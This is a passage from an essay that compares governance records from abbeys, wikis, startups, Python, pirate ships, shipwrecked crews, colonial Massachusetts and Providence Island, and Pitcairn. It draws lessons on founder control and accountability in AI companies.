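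Whether or not Shapira's theory of motives is right, he found a plain loophole. A term limit has little effect if it doesn't apply to the person who hands out the next job. An AI company could change the chair of its safety committee every three years and still have a compliant committee if one founder decided each chair's next job.

### How long the abbeys lasted

Benedictine monks follow a rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in the sixth century, and each of their abbeys governs itself. Their records cover a much longer period than those of any commune. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) uses historical chronicles to trace every Benedictine abbey for men that ever existed in Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and German-speaking Switzerland. The 133 abbeys include many that failed, so the sample largely avoids survivorship bias.

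On a simple count, these abbeys lasted 604 years on average. For a stricter count, the researchers ignored the years before 1000, when a distinct Benedictine way of life had not yet formed, and treated an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two. That gave 150 abbeys with an average life of 463 years.

Outside forces closed 79 of the 150 monasteries, mostly during the Reformation or when German states seized church property around 1803. Another 25 still exist, and six closed voluntarily. The remaining 40, about a quarter of the total, ended through what economists call agency problems, meaning that the people in charge served themselves or did the job badly. Half of those 40 failed through mismanagement, usually a mix of debt, poor discipline and too few recruits. The others lost control to someone else, such as a neighbouring abbey, or turned themselves into collegiate churches,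 whose clergy could own private property.

The figure of a quarter may understate the chance that an abbey would fail from within, because an abbey that the state closed in 1803 might have failed by itself in 1850. A failure rate per year of abbey life allows for this. The 150 abbeys existed for about 69,000 years in total, and one failed from within for roughly every 1,700 of those years. That is an impressive record, but it depends on separating internal causes from external ones. Rost and colleagues accept that excessive wealth or a bad reputation may have helped turn rulers against the monasteries, so some closures counted as external may have been partly internal. Some failures counted as internal may also have had external causes. The Bavarian abbey of Aura an der Saale, for example, closed in 1564 after both mismanagement and war, and they counted it as mismanagement.

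No abbey in the sample has failed from within since 1862, but states had closed most of the abbeys by then, so few were left that could fail. Rost and colleagues take the lack of failures as a sign that the abbeys' governance had become efficient.

### How monks check their abbot

The abbey's safeguards start before a new member has any power. A man who wants to join first lives with the monks for a few months, then spends a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows. The full members vote on whether to accept him. By the time he makes his final vow, they have watched him at work, meals and prayer for more than four years, and he has had as long to change his mind. Most of the burden falls before he commits, though the final vow then binds him for life.

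The abbot and his monks live under the same written rule. Its author died nearly 1,500 years ago, so no abbot can claim to be the only one who knows what it means, or rewrite it to suit himself. A monk who thinks the abbot lives too well can point to a text they have both promised to follow. In a founding community, by contrast, the person accused of breaking the rules may have written them.

The full members elect the abbot, with one vote each. Abbots traditionally served for life, though some abbeys have recently set a limit of twelve years. The abbot has wide powers over worship and business. He chooses his deputy, the prior, but the members decide whether his candidate is eligible. They also vote, as the chapter, on new members and large purchases. A smaller council of elected monks and some of the abbot's officials discusses contentious matters with him. He has to hear its objections,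 but it can bind him only in rare cases, so he can't blame it for the decision.

None of this helps if the abbot and the monks both misbehave, for instance by agreeing to live in luxury on the abbey's wealth. Visitation, an inspection by monks from other abbeys, is meant to catch such cases. The abbeys of a region usually belong to a congregation, an association whose representatives elect a president from among its abbots. Every four or five years, the congregation sends visitors to each abbey. They examine its finances and use questionnaires and interviews to ask about discipline, relations between the monks and their superiors, and abuse of authority. They know what to look for because they come from similar abbeys.

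Monks who have taken part in visitations told the researchers that the main purpose is to make a community reflect on itself. But visitation also has some authority behind it, because the congregation also settles disputes and supervises the election of abbots, and is itself subject to the Vatican.

### Elected and imposed abbots

All the abbeys in the sample followed roughly these rules, so Rost and colleagues had no abbeys without elections or visitation to compare them with. The abbeys may have lasted because they owned land, because the Church protected them, or because celibate monks had no legitimate heirs to divide the property. The rules may also have helped, but the survival figures can't show how much.

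Engelberg, a Swiss abbey founded in 1120, provides a partial comparison. Its monks usually chose their abbot freely, but outside powers sometimes manipulated the election. For *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (2010), Inauen, Rost and colleagues searched the abbey's chronicles for words such as "exemplary" and "incompetent" and sorted the abbots into good and bad. They could classify both the abbot and his election in 39 cases. Their percentages imply that seven of the ten abbots whom outsiders helped impose were bad, compared with four of the 29 whom the monks chose freely.

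Bad abbots also left sooner, after about seven and a half years on average compared with about nineteen for good ones, even though both normally held office for life. Johann Strin, who wasted the abbey's fortune and spent more time in Lucerne than in his monastery, lasted eight years. Inauen and colleagues attribute the shorter tenures to visitation and to pressure from the monks, whose goodwill an abbot needs. Strin's eight years were still expensive, and by the later fifteenth century the abbey's debts had become alarming.

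These are small numbers from one house. Outsiders may have interfered most when the abbey was already in trouble, which would make any abbot look worse. The chroniclers may also have been harsh on men whom outsiders had forced on the monks. But the gap between 70% and 14% is large, and the comparison is between elected and imposed leaders of the same community. It supports letting people choose the leader they work with, at least when the aim is to serve that community well.

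### The people outside the walls

Until the French Revolution, the abbot of Engelberg also ruled the surrounding valley. The monks elected him and could press him to resign, while the valley's residents had no vote. In 1488, under an abbot described in the records as lazy and careless, the residents revolted against the abbey.

Rost and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about copying monasteries. A group with strong common values can fall into groupthink, in which members take the group's goodness for granted and dismiss ideas from outside. It may also come to rely too heavily on a few experts, and blind trust in them can end in something like dictatorship. A lifelong vow makes it very hard to leave, which can discourage unhappy members who see no way out. An AI company with a strong mission has reason to worry about the first two risks, even though its staff can resign.

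Two English abbeys, Ampleforth and Downside, show how far such a group can go in protecting itself. Both ran schools and belonged to the English Benedictine Congregation. The monks elected their abbots, and the congregation inspected the abbeys through visitations. Yet for decades both abbeys avoided telling the police and social services about monks who had abused children. Alexis Jay, who chaired Britain's official inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA), called the monks "secretive, evasive and suspicious of anyone outside the English Benedictine Congregation" (The Tablet, 2018). In several cases the abbots confined a suspected abuser to the abbey or moved him to a parish, according to passages of IICSA's *Ampleforth and Downside* investigation report in The Catholic Herald.

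The abbots answered to the monks, and the visitors were also monks. The children and their parents could not vote for an abbot or call in a visitor. Visitors from the same order understand a community better than strangers do, but they share its interest in a good reputation. Evaluators embedded in AI companies raise the same concern if they come from the industry. The inquiry's report called for strictly separating the governance of the abbeys from that of the schools, which would take decisions about the children's safety away from the abbots.

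## Measurements of founder control in wikis, startups and software projects

Wikis, startups and volunteer software projects vary more in their rules than the abbeys did, and there are thousands of them. Their early power structure is also on record, because wiki software logs who holds special powers each week and startups know who sits on their boards. None of these groups is isolated, and a wiki contributor can easily leave. If leaders entrench themselves in these groups too, isolation can't be the only cause of entrenchment.

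### How wikis change as they grow

A wiki is a website that its readers can write and edit. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested Michels' iron law on wikis hosted by the company Wikia, which covered subjects such as video games and television series. They started with 76,473 wikis, selected the 1% with the most contributors, and kept 683 after discarding those with faulty data. The median wiki had seven administrators, who could delete pages and block other users. A wiki can have any number of administrators, so a shortage of posts can't explain why newcomers don't get one.

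Shaw and Hill recorded whether a wiki appointed a new administrator in a given week, how many edits administrators made to the pages where contributors discuss rules and policies, and how often administrators reversed edits by experienced contributors. They took these reversals as a sign that leaders and members wanted different things. Contributors counted as experienced if they had made at least five edits that nobody reversed and had no more than a quarter of their edits reversed, which excluded most vandals and spammers.

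The researchers divided the wikis' histories into 146,858 weeks and looked at how each measure changed with the number of registered people who had ever contributed. They used regression models with a separate baseline for each wiki, since some always have busier administrators than others. They also controlled for each wiki's age, number of pages, number of administrators and activity that week. Without the control for activity, a growing wiki would show more reversals simply because it had more edits.

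All three measures moved in the direction Michels predicted. All else equal, doubling the number of contributors lowered the odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week by about 14%. Such appointments happened in only 2% of weeks. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, kept gaining contributors until the data ended in 2010 but appointed no administrator after late 2005.

The other two effects were tiny. Doubling the number of contributors was associated with about 1.7% more policy edits by administrators and about 3% more reversals. The paper's text reports much larger effects (3% and 5% for every 1% growth in contributors), but the coefficients in its table imply 0.025% and 0.045%. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that the changes in a typical wiki amount to fractions of an edit per week. Their evidence that the leadership stays closed as a wiki grows is therefore much stronger than their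 evidence that leaders turn against the members.

### What the wiki records leave out

The records can't show whether entrenched administrators governed worse. A small, stable group may be good at the job, and many of the reversed edits may have been mistakes. Shaw and Hill didn't measure article quality or contributor satisfaction. They also counted all administrators together, so their results don't separate founders from people promoted later. Because they chose wikis that had grown large, they would have missed any whose administrators drove everyone away in the first month.

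The leadership stayed closed even though a free licence let departing contributors take copies of the articles with them. Easy exit may even have helped to close it, because contributors annoyed at having an edit reversed could leave, as Hirschman's railway customers did, instead of campaigning for a new administrator. Similarly, AI researchers' freedom to join a rival probably won't open up a closed leadership by itself.

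### Founder control and the value of startups

In a startup, outsiders pay for a share of control. Noam Wasserman, a business school professor, describes founders as choosing between being "rich" and being "king". *The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) explains that founders who give up more of their shares to attract partners, staff and investors tend to build more valuable companies but often lose the top job. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of the five seats on its board. The board then replaced him with a chief executive who had more business experience, and the company sold for $375 million in 2006. Cirne said he could never have achieved that himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. He kept control of the board at his next company.

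In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) tested this trade-off on 6,130 American startups in technology and the life sciences, using surveys from 2005 to 2012. He scored founder control from 0 to 2. A startup got one point if a founder was still chief executive (49% of startups) and another if founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats (21%). He measured each startup's value mainly by what investors judged it to be worth in its latest funding round, before adding their own money.

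About half of the startups answered the survey more than once, so Wasserman could compare each of these with itself at different times, which removes fixed differences between startups, such as the quality of the original idea. Each extra point of founder control went with a valuation about 15% lower. A comparison across all the startups gave about 18%. Wasserman reports reductions of 17.1% and 22.0%, but those figures are how much more a startup was worth with one point less of founder control. On the lower estimate, a startup worth $20 million with a score of 0 would be worth about $17 million with a score of 1 and $14.6 million with a 2. The difference appeared only in startups at least three years old.

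Wasserman's explanation is that a growing company needs skills and money its founder doesn't have. But he accepts that causation could also run the other way, because a startup with excellent prospects attracts investors, who then ask for board seats. Comparing the same startup across two surveys doesn't rule this out, because its prospects can improve in between. Investors also often agree on the price and take their board seats in the same deal, so a high valuation and a loss of founder control will tend to occur together whichever causes the other.

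Even if giving up control makes a startup more valuable, it may not make its leaders more accountable to anyone except investors. Suppose a board dismisses a founder who refused to sell customers' medical records, and the next chief executive sells them. The company's value may well rise, although its customers are worse off and had no say. An AI company's value could also fall because its founder delayed a product after a bad safety test. In both cases, Wasserman's data would link the founder's control to a lower valuation.

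### The case for founder control

Founders may be the only people in a company with both the power and the wish to put its mission ahead of its financial value. Investors mostly want a return, and Wasserman notes that they can press a startup to "swing for the fences", growing faster at a greater risk of total failure. A founder who keeps them out may therefore make the company safer. Founders also understand the product and the reasons for earlier decisions. They usually own a large stake, so they suffer from their own mistakes, while hired managers may put their careers first. If a founder loses power, it may go to people who care less about the mission. Anthropic's co-founders, who hold special voting shares, could make all of these arguments.

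Another argument for founder control rests on famous successes. *Rich vs. King in the Lean Startup* (2011), a blog post about a Harvard Business School course, observes that in almost all the startups with a large impact on its author's generation, the founding chief executive stayed "King", or in control, for a long time. This selects on the outcome, because it leaves out founders who kept control and failed. Wasserman's sample includes many companies that had not yet succeeded or failed, and in it founder control is associated with lower company value. But the median company in his sample had 26 employees, and an average over such companies can't rule out that founder control helps the rare company that becomes very large, as frontier AI companies have.

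The data support founder control in a company's first years. Wasserman found no measurable harm from it in startups up to two years old, when the work is mostly technical and the founder is often the best person to lead it. Founders who had started a company before also tended to keep more control and to have more valuable companies. These findings favour letting founders lead at first and planning for someone else to take over, but they don't support giving founders control for life.

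Neither the wiki study nor the startup study measured whether an organisation kept to its purpose, so neither tested the claim that founders protect the mission. Even if more data supported the claim, the votes that let a founder refuse investors would also let the founder refuse the staff, the board and anyone else who thinks the founder has abandoned the mission.

### How Python replaced its founder

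Guido van Rossum started the programming language Python and led it for about 28 years. Other volunteers, known as core developers, maintained it with him, but he had the final say on changes to the language. His half-joking title was "benevolent dictator for life". Brett Cannon, a core developer, credited van Rossum with giving the language a consistent design that voting by committee might have lost.

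In 2018 a proposal for a small syntax addition set off a bitter argument among Python's developers. *Python post-Guido* (Edge, 2018) describes enormous threads on two mailing lists and two polls that went against the idea. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, had become one of the proposal's authors, and he approved it anyway. He resigned as final authority on 12 July in an email that *Transfer of power* (Selivanov, 2018) quotes in full. He wrote that he was tired and never again wanted to fight so hard for a proposal and "find that so many people despise my decisions". He refused to name a successor and left the core developers to work out their own rules.

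Python had no charter saying who would take over van Rossum's powers, so an informal group of developers who had met in person at a working session settled on a voting method and a deadline for choosing a new system, much as Freeman's circles of friends settled matters before a meeting. Edge's *Python gets a new governance model* (2018) quotes the developer Nathaniel Smith, who publicly objected that some people were trying to "steamroller" the others. The group reopened the question and chose a different method, which required the winning plan to beat every other plan head-to-head. Routine work continued as before because van Rossum had long since left most of it to others.

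Of the 94 people entitled to vote, 62 chose among seven plans for governing Python. The winning plan, which Smith had co-written, created a steering council of five elected by the core developers. According to the tallies in *Python governance vote (December 2018)* (2018), it beat a new single leader by 44 votes to 15, a plan with no central authority by 40 to 22, and a council of outsiders by 55 to 6. The developers thus chose by a wide margin to make the council accountable to themselves, and the many people who use Python without maintaining it got no vote.

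Van Rossum then stood for election and won one of the five seats on the first council in February 2019 (Durbin, 2019, *2019 Steering Council Election Results*). He was not among the five members of the second council, announced that December (Ewa, 2019). In under eighteen months, the founder had gone from sole authority to one vote in five and then to no seat.

### What Python's charter says

Python's *PEP 13* (2018) serves as the project's charter. The core team elects a new council after each major release of the language, which now means about once a year. Council members can serve any number of terms. The council can accept or reject any proposed change to Python, but only the core team can amend the charter, by two-thirds of the votes cast.

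No more than two council members may work for the same employer, which guards against capture by an outside faction even when every member is honest. If three of the five highest-placed candidates share an employer, the lowest of the three loses the seat to the next candidate. If a member later changes jobs or one company buys another, and this breaks the limit, someone has to resign. Łukasz Langa, a core developer, had warned during the 2018 debate that a company could take over a council of three by employing two of its members. A contributor to *Flaw in PEP 8015 vote for Steering Committee* asked readers to imagine the headlines if Microsoft had gained a majority on the council by buying the software site GitHub.

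Any core team member can call a vote of no confidence in one council member or the whole council, and only one other person needs to second it within a week. The vote lasts two weeks and passes if two-thirds of the voters support it. Removing the whole council triggers an immediate election. The council can expel people from the core team if at least four of its five members agree, but not during a no-confidence vote. Otherwise a threatened council could expel its opponents before they finished voting.

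Members invoked the removal rule in 2024, after a core developer received a three-month suspension. One council member replied in *Calling for a Vote of No Confidence* that it was important for core developers to be able to hold the council accountable. The motion did not go ahead. In the discussion *Shedding light on a three-month suspension*, one critic complained of "lots and lots of silence" from those in power. Another participant answered that the core developers could vote the council out and that few of them seemed to disagree with it. Both could be right, since most members may have supported the suspension even though they would have found it hard to judge with so little explanation from the council.

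Python's handover shows that a group can write workable rules after its founder leaves, provided that no one else has already seized the founder's powers. It doesn't show how to remove a founder who wants to stay. Van Rossum left by choice, he had no shares that would let him overrule the vote, and unhappy developers could always have copied the code and started a rival version.

The council may now be developing the problem Michels described. The 2020 and 2021 elections drew ten candidates each, but only six people stood for the five seats in 2025 (*Steering Council election*, 2025). Turnout was still healthy, with 74 of 106 eligible voters taking part (Durbin, 2025). Three of the winners were starting their sixth terms (*Steering Council results*). The core team can still dismiss any council member, but it would have few volunteers to replace them.

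## Ships and settlements compared under different rules

Ships and early colonies were far more isolated than any software project. Python's developers could have copied the code and started again without van Rossum, but a sailor in mid-Atlantic had no such choice. A few pairs of ships or colonies faced similar conditions under different rules.

The economist Peter Leeson compared merchant ships with the pirate ships of the early eighteenth century in an article, *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), and a book, *The Invisible Hook* (2009). Many pirates had worked on merchant ships first, so many of the same men sailed the same seas under both sets of rules.

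### Why merchant captains had so much power

A merchant ship usually belonged to a group of investors, often a dozen or more, who stayed ashore. Once it sailed, they couldn't see whether the crew was damaging the cargo, eating too much or selling goods for themselves. The crew might also steal the ship. So the owners appointed a captain to watch the crew and gave him control of food, wages, work and punishment. They often gave him a small share in the ship too, or chose a relative, so that he would lose something by betraying them.

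An elected captain would have suited the crew but not the owners, because sailors on fixed wages had good reason to vote for an easygoing man who let them steal cargo. In Leeson's account, giving the captain near-absolute command was a sensible solution for the owners, but the sailors suffered under it.

A captain could use his powers over the crew for his own profit. He could cut rations and keep what he saved, or dock a man's wages for an offence that never happened. Anyone who objected risked a beating for disobedience. English law let sailors sue for their wages, but only once they were back in port, and a court might then have to choose between a sailor's word and the captain's. Leeson accepts that the law and the need to hire future crews restrained many captains, but these checks worked slowly, and a voyage could last many months.

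### How pirates divided the captain's job

Pirates stole their ships, so they had no owners ashore to satisfy. The crew shared the loot and the danger, which gave them a reason to choose a capable captain. Pirate crews were also much larger than merchant crews. Leeson puts the average at about 80 men, based on figures for 37 pirate ships between 1716 and 1726, while a 200-ton merchant ship carried 13 to 17.

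Eighty men can't hold a vote while another ship is firing at them, so the crew gave the captain absolute authority when they were fighting, chasing a ship or being chased. The rest of the time, an elected quartermaster handed out the food and loot, settled quarrels and punished offenders. The crew also elected the captain, and could depose either man. A captain could therefore demand instant obedience in battle, but he couldn't starve or cheat a sailor who had voted against him.

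In 1718, the crew of the pirate captain Charles Vane was closing on a ship that turned out to be a French warship, and most of the men wanted to fight it. Vane ordered a retreat and they obeyed, because the decision was his during a chase. The next day they voted to brand him a coward and replace him. This arrangement lets a leader act freely in an emergency and lets the group judge him straight afterwards. It depends on everyone knowing when the emergency has ended, which was easy for men who could see the other ship disappear. It would be harder for the staff of an AI company whose leaders describe the race with their rivals as a permanent emergency.

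Each crew also wrote articles, a charter for the voyage that every member had to accept. Commonplace's *Capitalists of the Caribbean*, a review of Leeson's book, says the articles typically covered the division of plunder, punishments for theft, rewards for good work and compensation for injuries. The captain ate and slept much as his men did. Under the articles of Bartholomew Roberts, one of the most successful pirates, the captain and quartermaster each took two shares of the plunder and an ordinary sailor took one. A pirate captain, like the officers of the printers' union, therefore lost little by leaving office.

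### How good the pirate evidence is

Much of what Leeson reports comes from *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724), whose author used the name Captain Charles Johnson and has never been firmly identified. Its second volume describes a pirate utopia in Madagascar that historians generally regard as fiction. William Snelgrave, a slave-ship captain whom pirates captured in 1719, provides some independent support for the quartermaster's role, since he also wrote that the quartermaster could overrule the captain.

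The reviewer for Commonplace thinks the book raises good questions but complains that Leeson starts from an economic theory and looks for sources to fit it, relies heavily on a few published works, and makes them hard to trace. These criticisms cast more doubt on how common and orderly pirate democracy was than on whether it existed.

Even if every detail is right, the articles may deserve only part of the credit. Eighty armed men could remove a captain with or without a voting rule, and the review mentions mutiny as the other way pirate captains lost command. Fifteen merchant sailors were weaker, and they faced prison or hanging if they rebelled. The articles may have recorded an existing balance of strength. They probably still helped, because a crew with an agreed way to replace its captain can do so without fighting him.

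None of this protected the people pirates robbed. Leeson argues that pirates tortured some captives partly to build a reputation, so that the next ship would surrender without a fight. The captain answered to his crew, and the crew wanted plunder, so accountability to the crew made the group better at harming outsiders. Hornigold's crew, for example, removed him as captain because he refused to attack English ships.

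### Two wrecks on one island

In 1864 two ships were wrecked at opposite ends of uninhabited Auckland Island, about 400 kilometres south of New Zealand's Stewart Island. The two groups of survivors never met. New Zealand Geographic's *A tale of two shipwrecks* recounts that the schooner Grafton ran onto rocks in early January with five men aboard. All five got ashore and were still alive when they left the island more than eighteen months later.

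The Invercauld, a much larger ship, broke up in May. Of its crew of 25, six drowned and 19 reached shore. Only three were alive when a passing ship rescued them after twelve months and ten days, according to an 1865 press report reprinted in NZETC's *Castaway on the Auckland Isles*.

The Grafton's captain, Thomas Musgrave, lost his legal authority when the ship was wrecked. NZETC's *Wrecked on a Reef* quotes a February diary entry in which he admitted that he no longer held any command over the men. They still did what he told them, but their manner suggested that he might do it himself.

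The party gave Musgrave a different kind of authority by electing him. Yacht's *Shipwreck of two crews with different outcomes* adds that the men chose him regardless of his rank and kept the right to replace him if he abused his power. He assigned the daily work and made sure everyone followed the rules, which the men had written in his Bible and read aloud every Sunday. The men, including the mate, François Raynal, took turns cooking. Musgrave and Raynal had owned the biscuit, flour and tobacco from the wreck, and they shared them out equally.

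On the Invercauld's side of the island, the officers kept their ranks. The captain, George Dalgarno, seemed too shocked to organise a search for food or shelter, yet he and his two mates went on ordering the ship's boys to fetch their water and shell their limpets. Both boys were dead by the end of July. Robert Holding, a 23-year-old seaman, was the best at finding food, but he had no authority over anyone. When he refused to fetch roots for the second mate, the mate drew a knife on him. Holding took charge only near the end, when he, Dalgarno and the first mate were the last men left. Once a ship arrived, Dalgarno asserted his rank again and kept Holding from saying who had led.

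Dalgarno failed as a leader mainly by doing too little, unlike a brutal merchant captain. A rule for removing leaders who abuse their power, such as the Grafton party's, might not have covered Dalgarno. Python's charter is better here because its members can dismiss a council for any reason.

### Supplies, season and character

The castaways' supplies differed as much as their rules. The wreck of the Grafton stayed upright beside the beach, and the men salvaged sails, rope, planks, tools and a rifle. They later forged its iron into nails for the boat in which three of them escaped. The Invercauld broke up below high cliffs, and its crew saved only a few pounds of biscuit and salt pork. The Grafton party also landed in summer and had months to build a hut and learn to hunt sea lions. The Invercauld's men landed just before winter and had nearly four times as many people to feed.

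Nine of the 19 men who got ashore from the Invercauld had died by the end of May, about three weeks after the wreck. Better leadership might have saved some of them, but cold and hunger would probably have killed several under any rules. Of the ten who lived into June, three survived. That is still far worse than the Grafton's five out of five, but the gap is smaller than when all 19 men are counted.

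Contemporaries credited the leaders' character. Reviewing Musgrave's book in 1866, The Spectator argued that the captain and mate held the party together by moral authority. As evidence, it cited the two men who stayed behind when Musgrave, Raynal and one of the sailors took the boat to get help. Within five weeks, the two had quarrelled so badly that they were about to live apart when Musgrave came back for them. This suggests that the leaders mattered, but the party's rules could hardly have kept working with only two of its five members, who couldn't outvote each other or ask a third to settle a dispute.

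Raynal may also have embellished the story of the rules. He published his book for a wide public in 1869, and his logbook and private diary have since disappeared. One later critic called the book highly romanticised. A newspaper article in the National Library of New Zealand's collection compared his account of a mountain climb with Musgrave's diary and found that they didn't match. Musgrave's complaints about the men sound less brotherly than Raynal's memories, though neither man describes anything like the knife fight at the other end of the island.

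The wrecks provide only two observations, even though they involved 24 men, because everyone in a party shared the same leaders, beach and weather. Two cases can't show that an election saved the Grafton's crew, but the crew's survival does show that a group in deadly surroundings can choose its leader, share its food equally and survive.

### The settlers who asked to see their charter

The Massachusetts Bay Company began as a business. King Charles I chartered it in March 1629, and its backers included London merchants who planned to stay in England and live off the profits of furs and fish (Historic Ipswich, 2026). Most such companies governed their colonies from London, but this charter didn't say where the company had to meet. A group of members agreed to emigrate if they could take the charter and the government with them, and they sailed in 1630 under their governor, John Winthrop.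 The shareholders who stayed behind could no longer control the colony just by going to a meeting and voting.

The move put power closer to the people it affected, though at first very few of them shared in it. The charter gave the company's members, called freemen, the power to make its laws at a meeting called the general court. In Massachusetts, however, Winthrop and a small group of magistrates made the laws. In 1631 they admitted more than a hundred settlers as freemen, but limited later admissions to church members. Women, servants and anyone a congregation had not accepted had no vote. The freemen could elect magistrates, but most had never seen the charter, which set out their other rights.

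In April 1634, each town sent two men to prepare for the next general court. *Winthrop's Journal* records that these men "desired a sight of the patent". They read in it that the general court should make all the laws, and went to the governor to ask about this.

Winthrop answered that the charter had assumed a small company. He said the freemen were now too numerous to make laws together, and that too few men were qualified to do it for them. He offered a committee that could review the laws once a year and refuse taxes or land grants, but not pass new laws. Michels would have recognised this argument from size and expertise. Winthrop seems to have believed it, since he later wrote that the best part of a community is always the smallest, and the wiser part of that is smaller still.

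The freemen took more than Winthrop had offered. When the general court met on 14 May, the minister John Cotton preached that a magistrate should not lose his office without just cause, any more than a man should lose his land without a trial. The freemen then voted Winthrop out and made his deputy, Thomas Dudley, governor. They decided that the court would meet four times a year and that each town would send deputies with full power to make laws and grant land. Every freeman kept his own vote for the magistrates. The freemen also questioned some magistrates about past errors and fined them, but cancelled the fines before the meeting ended.

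Winthrop entertained the new governor at his house, and the freemen elected Winthrop again three years later. His good grace and the charter both made the change easier. The freemen could point to their right in a document that Winthrop himself relied on for his authority, so they didn't have to invent or seize one. They had held that right for up to three years without using it because they had no copy of the charter. The staff or trustees of an AI company could also have rights they don't use if they have never read its charter closely.

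### Elected deputies and the people they ruled

That same summer the king's council in London demanded the charter back. The colony's leaders first decided not to answer. When a second letter came, they replied that only the general court could send the charter, and that it would not meet until September. They were putting off the king by citing a rule that had just made them answerable to the freemen. They had cause to stall, because the royal government was unsympathetic to the settlers' liberties, but an isolated group can use the same excuse against a more trustworthy inspector.

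The elected court could also be harsh to a minority. The town of Salem chose Roger Williams as its church's teacher while he was in trouble for saying, among other things, that magistrates should not punish purely religious offences. In 1635 Salem asked the court for land it considered its own, and the court refused because of Williams. Salem's church wrote to the other churches to protest, and the court then shut out Salem's deputies until they made amends for the letter. In October it ordered Williams to leave the colony within six weeks. Winthrop notes that every minister but one approved.

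Salem had a vote, a petition and deputies, but lost all three disputes because the majority was against it. Only a right that the majority couldn't override, or a court outside the colony, would have helped.

### A Puritan colony run from London

Putting outsiders in charge does not solve the problem by itself. In 1630 another Puritan company settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua. According to Karen Kupperman's history *The Providence Island Company and Its Colony* (2009), the company's backers were the most prominent lay Puritans in England, and they intended the island to be the great Puritan colony. Some of them were also helping Massachusetts. Banbury Museum counts twenty subscribers, including the Earl of Warwick and the parliamentary leader John Pym.

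These investors kept the government in London. Kupperman, quoted on the blog Isegoria, explains that they blamed the disorder in Virginia and Bermuda on divided councils in the colonies and greedy merchants at home. They expected a few like-minded men with full control to do better. They didn't let settlers own land, so a farmer who had cleared a field feared losing it and had little reason to experiment with new crops. The colony came to depend on slave labour and privateering (raiding enemy ships with official permission). Spain conquered it in 1641.

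The investors could overrule anyone on the island, but they knew little about events there. A settler's complaint had to cross an ocean to reach anyone who could act on it, and the reply had to cross back. Late in the 1630s the company cut rents and expanded the settlers' liberties, but the settlers rebelled again and sent a petition to England, according to American History Podcast's *Providence Island 7*. Benedictine visitors, by contrast, came to the abbey and questioned the monks in person.

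Control from outside was also not the same as outward accountability, because the outsiders in charge were not the people who bore the consequences. The enslaved workers and the crews of Spanish ships had no say in London. Shareholders in an AI company are outside its management in the same limited sense.

Providence Island might well have failed under any government. The encyclopedia entry *Providence Island Company* attributes the failure to poor soil, an unfavourable climate and the island's position in the middle of Spanish territory. Local elections would have changed none of these. They might not have prevented the privateering, since pirate crews readily voted for robbery when they shared the proceeds.

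The difference in wealth may also explain the difference in rules. According to Isegoria, investors gave up the Massachusetts charter because they expected little profit from a cold, rocky coast, and kept control of Providence Island because they expected a fortune. If so, an AI company's investors would be most reluctant to give up control just as its systems became most valuable.

People also sorted themselves between the two colonies. In *From company to colony*, the genealogist Robert Charles Anderson (2014) describes gentlemen who disliked losing their place at the top as Massachusetts became more self-governing. One of them, John Humfrey, got himself appointed governor of Providence Island in 1640 and tried to take Massachusetts settlers with him, but the Spanish captured the island first. If men who wanted to command preferred Providence Island, while those who wanted a vote preferred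 Massachusetts, some of the contrast between the colonies came from who settled there rather than from the rules.

### What the pairs share

In each pair, ordinary members fared better where they could replace a leader and knew the rules well enough to do it. Pirates accepted their articles before they sailed, and the Grafton's men heard their rules every week. The Massachusetts freemen are the most useful case because the same people lived under the same charter before and after they read it. They won the right to elect deputies within weeks of reading it, and differences in soil, supplies or the kind of settler can't explain that change.

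The better-governed groups also had leaders who lived among the members and depended on them. A pirate crew could outfight its captain, Musgrave couldn't have hauled up a boat alone, and Winthrop had no army. Rules may work mainly when leaders need the people who enforce them, and in these cases the effect of the rules can't be separated from the effect of that dependence.

With only three pairs, the more accountable group would come out ahead in all of them about one time in eight even if chance alone decided which group did better. Selection on the outcome makes such a result more likely, since two shipwrecked crews with different rules and the same fate would have attracted less attention. Each pair also has its own rival explanation, such as the size of pirate crews, the Grafton's salvaged tools or the Spanish fleet. Three unrelated causes would all favor the more accountable group only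 by coincidence, but a writer looking for a good contrast could easily have picked cases where they did.

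## Case histories of Pitcairn, Synanon and Rajneeshpuram

Comparing pairs of ships and colonies shows which group did better but explains much less about how a group goes wrong. Three communities that failed badly left enough court judgments, petitions and recordings to trace their failures step by step. On Pitcairn Island, first one man and later a group of men held power that nobody checked. At Synanon, a drug rehabilitation community in California, the founder stopped obeying his own rules. At Rajneeshpuram, a religious commune in Oregon, the leader's secretary and her circle gave orders in his name.

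### Joshua Hill's rule on Pitcairn

Pitcairn is about two and a half miles long and lies roughly midway between New Zealand and Chile. Nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled there around 1790 with 19 Polynesians, because the navy was unlikely to find them there. One mutineer, John Adams, came to govern the island like a father, and his "word was law", according to a history on Whalesite. He died in 1829, and the three elders who took over provided little leadership.

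Joshua Hill landed on Pitcairn on 28 October 1832, when he was 59 (Nechtman, 2012, *Joshua Hill, the Self-Instituted King of Pitcairn Island*). He claimed that the British authorities had sent him to put the community in order. They hadn't, but the islanders couldn't quickly check, because a letter to London and its reply each had to wait for a passing ship.

According to McLoughlin (1971), in *History of Government and Laws, Part 3*, Hill next replaced Nobbs, an English settler, as pastor and schoolteacher. He then expanded the three elders into a government of one chief elder, three elders, three sub-elders and four cadets, for a population of 79. He made laws through a privy council of himself and seven of these men. More islanders held office than before, but Hill dominated them all and may have appointed them himself.

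The only organised opposition came from Nobbs and two other outsiders, Buffett and Evans. Hill took their guns and kept them in his bedroom. His council also barred their children from inheriting land through their island mothers. In July 1833 it created the offence of high treason, and Evans later said that Hill gave him a dozen lashes for asking to see a copy of the new law. By contrast, the freemen of Massachusetts had won the right to elect lawmakers after asking to read their charter. Hill sentenced Buffett to 36 lashes, gave him about 24, and reserved the rest in case he misbehaved. In March 1834 all three men left on a whaling ship with their families.

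Hill then turned on the islanders who remained. He threatened to execute a girl for stealing yams, and when her father, Arthur Quintal, protested, Hill drew a sword and wounded him slightly. Other islanders took the sword away, ending his rule. The exiles were back by October. Hill stayed on without power until the navy removed him in 1838, after an inquiry aboard a warship the year before.

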